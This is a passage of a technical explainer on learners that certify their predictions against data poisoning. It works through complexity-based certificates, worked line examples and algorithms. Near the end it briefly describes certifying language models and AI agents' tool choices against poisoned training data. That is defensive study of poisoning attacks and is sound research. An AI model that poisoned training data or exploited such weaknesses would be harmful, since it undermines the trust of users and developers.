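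The same happens with poisoned data, since Balcan and colleagues compare the lowest error rates achievable when each label is forced on the input, and here both are zero. Only the training inputs get certificates, and these are weak. If an input occurs once among m examples, a rule can give it the other label while making only one error, so the certified level is 1/m − 1/m = 0.

A user could choose a smaller class, but the target is then more likely to lie outside it. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (2026), the published version of their 2024 paper, Blum and Saless keep the flexible class and make the certificate depend on how simple the target is.

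### A certificate for simple targets

The user first picks a complexity measure C, which gives each rule h a number C(h). For inputs on a line, C(h) could be the number of alternations, meaning the number of times the label changes from left to right. An adversary may add up to b examples, with any inputs and labels, to a clean sample, which produces the received sample S′. For a test input x and a budget b, a regularized robustly-reliable learner returns a label y and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high, such that:

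- some rule of complexity c_low labels x as y and makes at most b mistakes on S′;
- no rule of complexity less than c_high gives x a different label and makes at most b mistakes on S′.

The label y is therefore correct if the adversary added at most b examples and C(h*) < c_high. If c_high is no greater than c_low, the learner abstains.

Blum and Saless show that the best such learner calculates, for each label y, the lowest complexity that can explain it:

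$$c_y=\min\{\,C(h):\ h(x)=y,\ h \text{ makes at most } b \text{ mistakes on } S'\,\}.$$

It returns the label with the lower value. That value is c_low, and the other label's value is c_high.

The target makes at most b mistakes on S′, so the value for the correct label is at most C(h*). If C(h*) is below c_high, the correct label can't be the one whose value is c_high, so it must be y. No learner can report a higher c_high, because the rule that attains the existing c_high might be the target, and the adversary might have added the examples that rule gets wrong.

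For any limit c on the target's complexity, the learner certifies exactly the inputs on which all rules with complexity at most c and at most b mistakes agree. For a fixed b, an adversary who only adds examples can't shrink this region, because added examples can only give a rule more mistakes, which leaves fewer rules to disagree. An adversary who replaces examples can also remove the ones that a false rule gets wrong. The certificates remain valid against b replacements, but some rules with up to 2b mistakes on the clean sample may then meet the limit of b mistakes.

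In the earlier interval example, all 100 training examples were negative and the basic learner abstained on every new input. With alternations as the measure and b = 0, the new learner gives a negative label to any input between two examples, with c_low = 0 and c_high = 2. The label is correct unless the target has at least two alternations, as a short positive interval does.

### Eleven points on a line

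Take eleven training examples with the following labels, from left to right, and a test input x in the middle:

− − − + + x + + − − − −

A rule that fits all eleven needs two alternations if it labels x positive and four if it labels x negative, because it then has to switch to negative at x and back to positive. For b = 0, the learner therefore returns a positive label with c_low = 2 and c_high = 4.

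Simpler rules become possible if they may make mistakes. The next table gives the certified label for each combination of budget and limit on the target's alternations. "No rule" means that no rule satisfies both the budget and the limit, so at least one of the user's assumptions is false.

| Most alternations the target may have | b = 0 or 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 to 6 | b = 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
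| 0 | No rule | No rule | No rule | Negative | Abstains |
| 1 | No rule | No rule | Positive | Abstains | Abstains |
| 2 or 3 | Positive | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| 4 or more | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

A rule allowed two mistakes can misclassify both positives on one side of x and label x negative with only two alternations. The positive label needs just as many, so the learner abstains at b = 2 whatever the user's limit.

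At b = 3, a rule that is positive up to the last positive example and negative afterwards has one alternation and gets only the first three examples wrong. Any rule with at most one alternation that labels x negative makes at least four mistakes. The learner again certifies a positive label for x, but only for targets with at most one alternation.

At b = 4, the rule that labels everything negative becomes possible, and the certified label changes to negative. This certificate applies only if the target has no alternations, in which case all four positive examples are false. So the same eleven examples support opposite certificates under different assumptions, and the user must decide which assumptions are credible.

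Blum and Saless also bound coverage for this measure when the clean sample is random. If the target has c alternations, then with probability at least 1−δ the learner can certify all but a fraction ε of inputs, whatever the adversary adds, once the sample size reaches

$$\frac{2c}{\varepsilon}\left(2(b+1)+8\ln\frac{2c}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof places an interval of probability ε/(2c) on each side of every alternation. A sample this large probably has at least b+1 examples in each interval, so any rule with at most b mistakes correctly labels at least one example in each. The rule must then alternate wherever the target does, which uses all c of its alternations. With two alternations, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the sample needs about 3,800 examples for b = 5 and about 11,000 for b = 50.

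The theorem requires each side of every alternation to have room for such an interval, which excludes very short positive intervals. More data also stops helping if b grows with the sample. If b is 1 per cent of the sample, the formula can't guarantee more than 92 per cent coverage for two alternations.

### Measures based on distance and other choices

Alternations are a property of the rule alone. Other measures also use the test input or the training data.

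The local margin of a rule at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the rule labels differently, and the complexity is 1 divided by this distance. Even if every rule is allowed, the largest margin a rule can have while labelling x as y is simple to calculate. It is the distance from x to the (b+1)st nearest example with a label other than y.

In the running threshold example, 0.45 lies between the negative example at 0.40 and the positive example at 0.46. With b = 0, a positive label allows a margin of 0.05 and a negative label only 0.01. The learner returns a positive label with complexity levels of 20 and 100, so the label is correct if the target's boundary is more than 0.01 from 0.45. If the true threshold is 0.46, 0.45 is negative, but the certificate doesn't apply because the point is exactly 0.01 from the boundary.

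The reasoning works in any number of dimensions and for any number of classes. If more than b positive examples are closer to x than the target's boundary is, at least one of them is genuine, so x must have the same label. But when there are many dimensions, even the nearest example is usually far away. Among 10,000 uniform points in a 100-dimensional unit cube, the nearest to a random test input is typically a little over 3 away, while the average distance is about 4.1. A certificate would then require the target to keep the same label across a large part of the cube.

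The global margin is the smallest distance from the rule's boundary to the test input or any clean training example. For a test input at 0.45, the best boundary that gives a positive label is at 0.425, halfway to the training example at 0.40, so the margin is 0.025. The best boundary that gives a negative label is at 0.455, halfway to the example at 0.46, so the margin is 0.005.

Blum and Saless treat two further measures of complexity. The first, interval probability mass, applies to inputs on a line and is higher for rules whose intervals contain few training examples. With 100 examples, an interval that contains one of them adds 50 to a rule's complexity, while one that contains fifty adds about 2. The second measure is the degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the label. On a line, a polynomial of degree k can produce at most k alternations.

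### Certifying without retraining

The general method forces each label on x by adding copies of x with that label to the training data, as with an ERM oracle, but then finds the simplest rule with at most b mistakes. For complexity measures that don't depend on the data, the learner can find the simplest rule once, during training, which gives y and c_low. But computing c_high requires a new search for every test input, which amounts to retraining the classifier.

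For alternations, dynamic programming avoids this. The learner sorts the examples and fills in tables from left to right. Let P(i, j) be the fewest alternations in a rule that labels the ith example positive and makes at most j mistakes on the first i examples, and let N(i, j) be the same for a rule that labels it negative. If the ith example is positive, one form of the recursion is

$$\begin{aligned}P(i,j)&=\min\{P(i-1,j),\ N(i-1,j)+1\},\\ N(i,j)&=\min\{N(i-1,j-1),\ P(i-1,j-1)+1\}.\end{aligned}$$

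The second line uses up one of the allowed mistakes because the rule gets the ith example wrong. For a negative example, P and N swap roles. A second pair of tables works from right to left.

When x arrives, the learner looks up the entries on either side of it. It tries each way of dividing the b mistakes between left and right, and adds one alternation for each neighbour whose label differs from the one it is testing for x. In the example with eleven points and b = 0, each side needs one alternation and the point next to x is positive on both sides. The total is therefore two if x is labelled positive and four if x is labelled negative, since a negative label differs from both neighbours.

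This takes time O(b) once the learner has located x. With 10,000 examples and b = 100, the four tables together have about four million entries, but each test input then needs fewer than a thousand sums. Computing results for every budget up to b_max takes time of order b_max² with the direct method. A faster way of combining the tables takes about (b_max + c_max)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, where c_max is the largest entry.

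For the global margin, Blum and Saless fix a margin r and ask how few examples the learner must discard to make it possible. Two examples with different labels that are less than 2r apart can't both have that margin, so the learner must discard at least one. If a graph links every such pair, the learner needs to discard a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of examples that touches every link. It can then give each point the label of its nearest remaining example, and this rule has the required margin.

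Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard in general. But with two classes, every link joins a positive example to a negative one, so the smallest cover is the same size as the largest matching, which is a set of links that share no endpoints. Fast algorithms can find this matching. The learner computes matchings in advance for all relevant margins.

If the learner then labels x positive, it has to discard every negative example less than 2r from x. If there are more than b of these, the margin is impossible. Otherwise the learner updates the stored matching instead of computing a new one. It uses binary search to find the largest margin that stays within the budget.

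In the table below, n is the number of training examples, m is the number of links when the preparation ends, and k is the number of examples that x forces the learner to discard.

| Complexity measure | Preparation | Work for each test input |
|---|---|---|
| Alternations | Tables with about nb entries each | O(b) |
| Local margin | None | Distances to all n examples |
| Global margin, two classes | O(n² log n + m²) | O(k(k + m)) for each margin tried |
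| Global margin, three or more classes | No efficient method unless P = NP | NP-hard |
| Interval probability mass | Tables with about n³ entries each | A search through the tables |
| Polynomial degree | One search for the simplest rule | Another search |

The preparation for the global margin can stop as soon as the smallest cover exceeds b examples. At that point b+1 examples touch every link, so m is at most (b+1)n.

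With three or more classes, links can form triangles and other odd cycles, and the shortcut through matchings no longer works. Blum and Saless prove that the problem is then NP-hard by encoding a known hard problem in it. They start from a network in which every node has three neighbours, and colour the nodes with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. Each node becomes a training example, its colour becomes the label, and its coordinates record which links it belongs to. Neighbours then differ in four coordinates and other pairs in six, so a suitable margin reproduces the original network exactly. The problem is still manageable when the budget b is small, because the learner can try discarding either end of each remaining link. This produces at most 2^b branches, or about 1,000 for b = 10.

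*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, a short summary of this work, suggests more generally that fast certification at test time can sometimes replace full retraining without weakening the guarantee. The evidence so far comes from inputs on a line and from margins between two classes.

### What is known for neural networks

None of these algorithms works for neural networks in general, and Balcan and colleagues list an efficient implementation for networks as an open question in their 2023 paper. A user could try that paper's penalty method for estimating the reliability radius with ordinary training methods. The penalty method searches near the test input z for a point on which two rules disagree.

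The guarantee requires the exact minimum, which gradient descent on two networks may not find. If a class can fit any labelling, that minimum is zero at every new input z, because one network can fit the data with z labelled positive and another can fit it with z labelled negative. A positive radius for such a class therefore means that the solver failed to find the minimum.

The same problem affects a simpler heuristic. Suppose a user trains a network that labels x positive, then tries to train another that fits all the data but labels x negative. If the second attempt succeeds, the user knows that a reliable learner must abstain on x. But a failed attempt doesn't certify anything, because some other setting of the weights may fit the data and label x negative.

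Repeating the search gives only statistical evidence. If 300 independent training runs all produce networks that fit the data and label x positive, the user can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs would produce a negative label. This bound describes the training procedure, so it supports the positive label only if the target resembles the rules that training tends to find. An adversary may have chosen x because the target differs from those rules there.

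With a complexity limit, the learner can safely use a heuristic to estimate c_low, because an estimate that is too high only causes extra abstentions. An estimate of c_high that is too high can cause false certificates, so the learner needs proof that no network simpler than the estimate gives x the other label within the mistake budget. In the example with eleven points, checking every rule with at most three alternations would prove this for c_high = 4, but trying a few thousand random rules would not.

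Recent certificates for networks avoid this search by certifying stability instead. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses the fact that training an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss is equivalent to training a support vector machine. Its certificate can therefore determine in polynomial time whether a given number of false labels could change a prediction, even on common image benchmarks. For networks of finite width, a different certificate in the paper bounds how far poisoning can move the parameters.

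These methods analyse one training procedure on many possible datasets, whereas a certificate of correctness has to consider every sufficiently simple rule that could be the target. The link to support vector machines might still help with clean data. If the complexity measure is the norm that such a machine minimizes, finding the simplest function that fits the data and gives x a chosen label, both with a fixed margin, is a convex problem. The user would need to know an upper bound on the target's norm, and allowing b mistakes would make the search much harder.

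*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends stability certificates to language models. In one example, it certifies that no adversary could change the opening tokens of an answer by altering fewer than 250 training inputs. The paper also certifies an AI agent's choice of tools when 0.5 per cent of the data is poisoned. Like other stability certificates, these don't show that an answer is correct.

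### Can a user check the complexity limit?

No finite sample can confirm an upper limit on the target's complexity. If nobody has added examples, the eleven points prove that the target has at least two alternations, but the target could have a hundred more alternations between neighbouring examples.

Realizability has the same weakness. If the complexity measure ignores the data, a certificate with a complexity limit of c is the same as the basic certificate for the class of rules with complexity at most c, but the user doesn't have to choose the class in advance and can see how strong an assumption each prediction needs.

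In the earlier example, the target is positive only from 0.46 to 0.80. The training inputs stopped at 0.70, and the threshold learner wrongly certified 0.90 as positive. With alternations as the measure and b = 0, the learner again returns a positive label at 0.90, but with c_low = 1 and c_high = 2. The certificate doesn't cover this target, because the target has two alternations. If the input is the dose of a drug that may stop working at high doses, a user would know not to rely on this label.

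A wrong limit, like a failure of realizability, does less harm if test inputs come from the training distribution. For such inputs, the same PAC bound keeps false certificates rare on clean data with b = 0, because rules with at most c alternations have VC dimension c + 1.

The choice of measure is harder to defend than the choice of limit, because it can reverse the certified label. Suppose a 1 mg dose is labelled negative, a 10 mg dose is labelled positive, and the test input is 4 mg. In milligrams, 4 is closer to 1, so the certified label is negative. On a logarithmic scale, 4 is closer to 10, so the certified label is positive. The first certificate assumes that the target's label stays the same for more than 3 mg on either side of 4 mg, and the second assumes that it stays the same from 1.6 mg to 10 mg. These assumptions can't both be true, and the two examples don't show which one is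 false.

Subject knowledge can sometimes limit how complex the target could be. A pharmacologist may know that a drug's effect never reverses as the dose rises, which limits the target to one alternation. For neural networks, a complexity measure might count parameters or add up the sizes of the weights, but hardly anyone could say how large a network the true rule for spam requires.

A user who can't name a limit can still compare predictions. Suppose two inputs have c_high values of 6 and 4, under the same budget and a measure that does not depend on the data. The first input's certificate then holds whenever the second's does. The user can have a person check the inputs with the lowest c_high.
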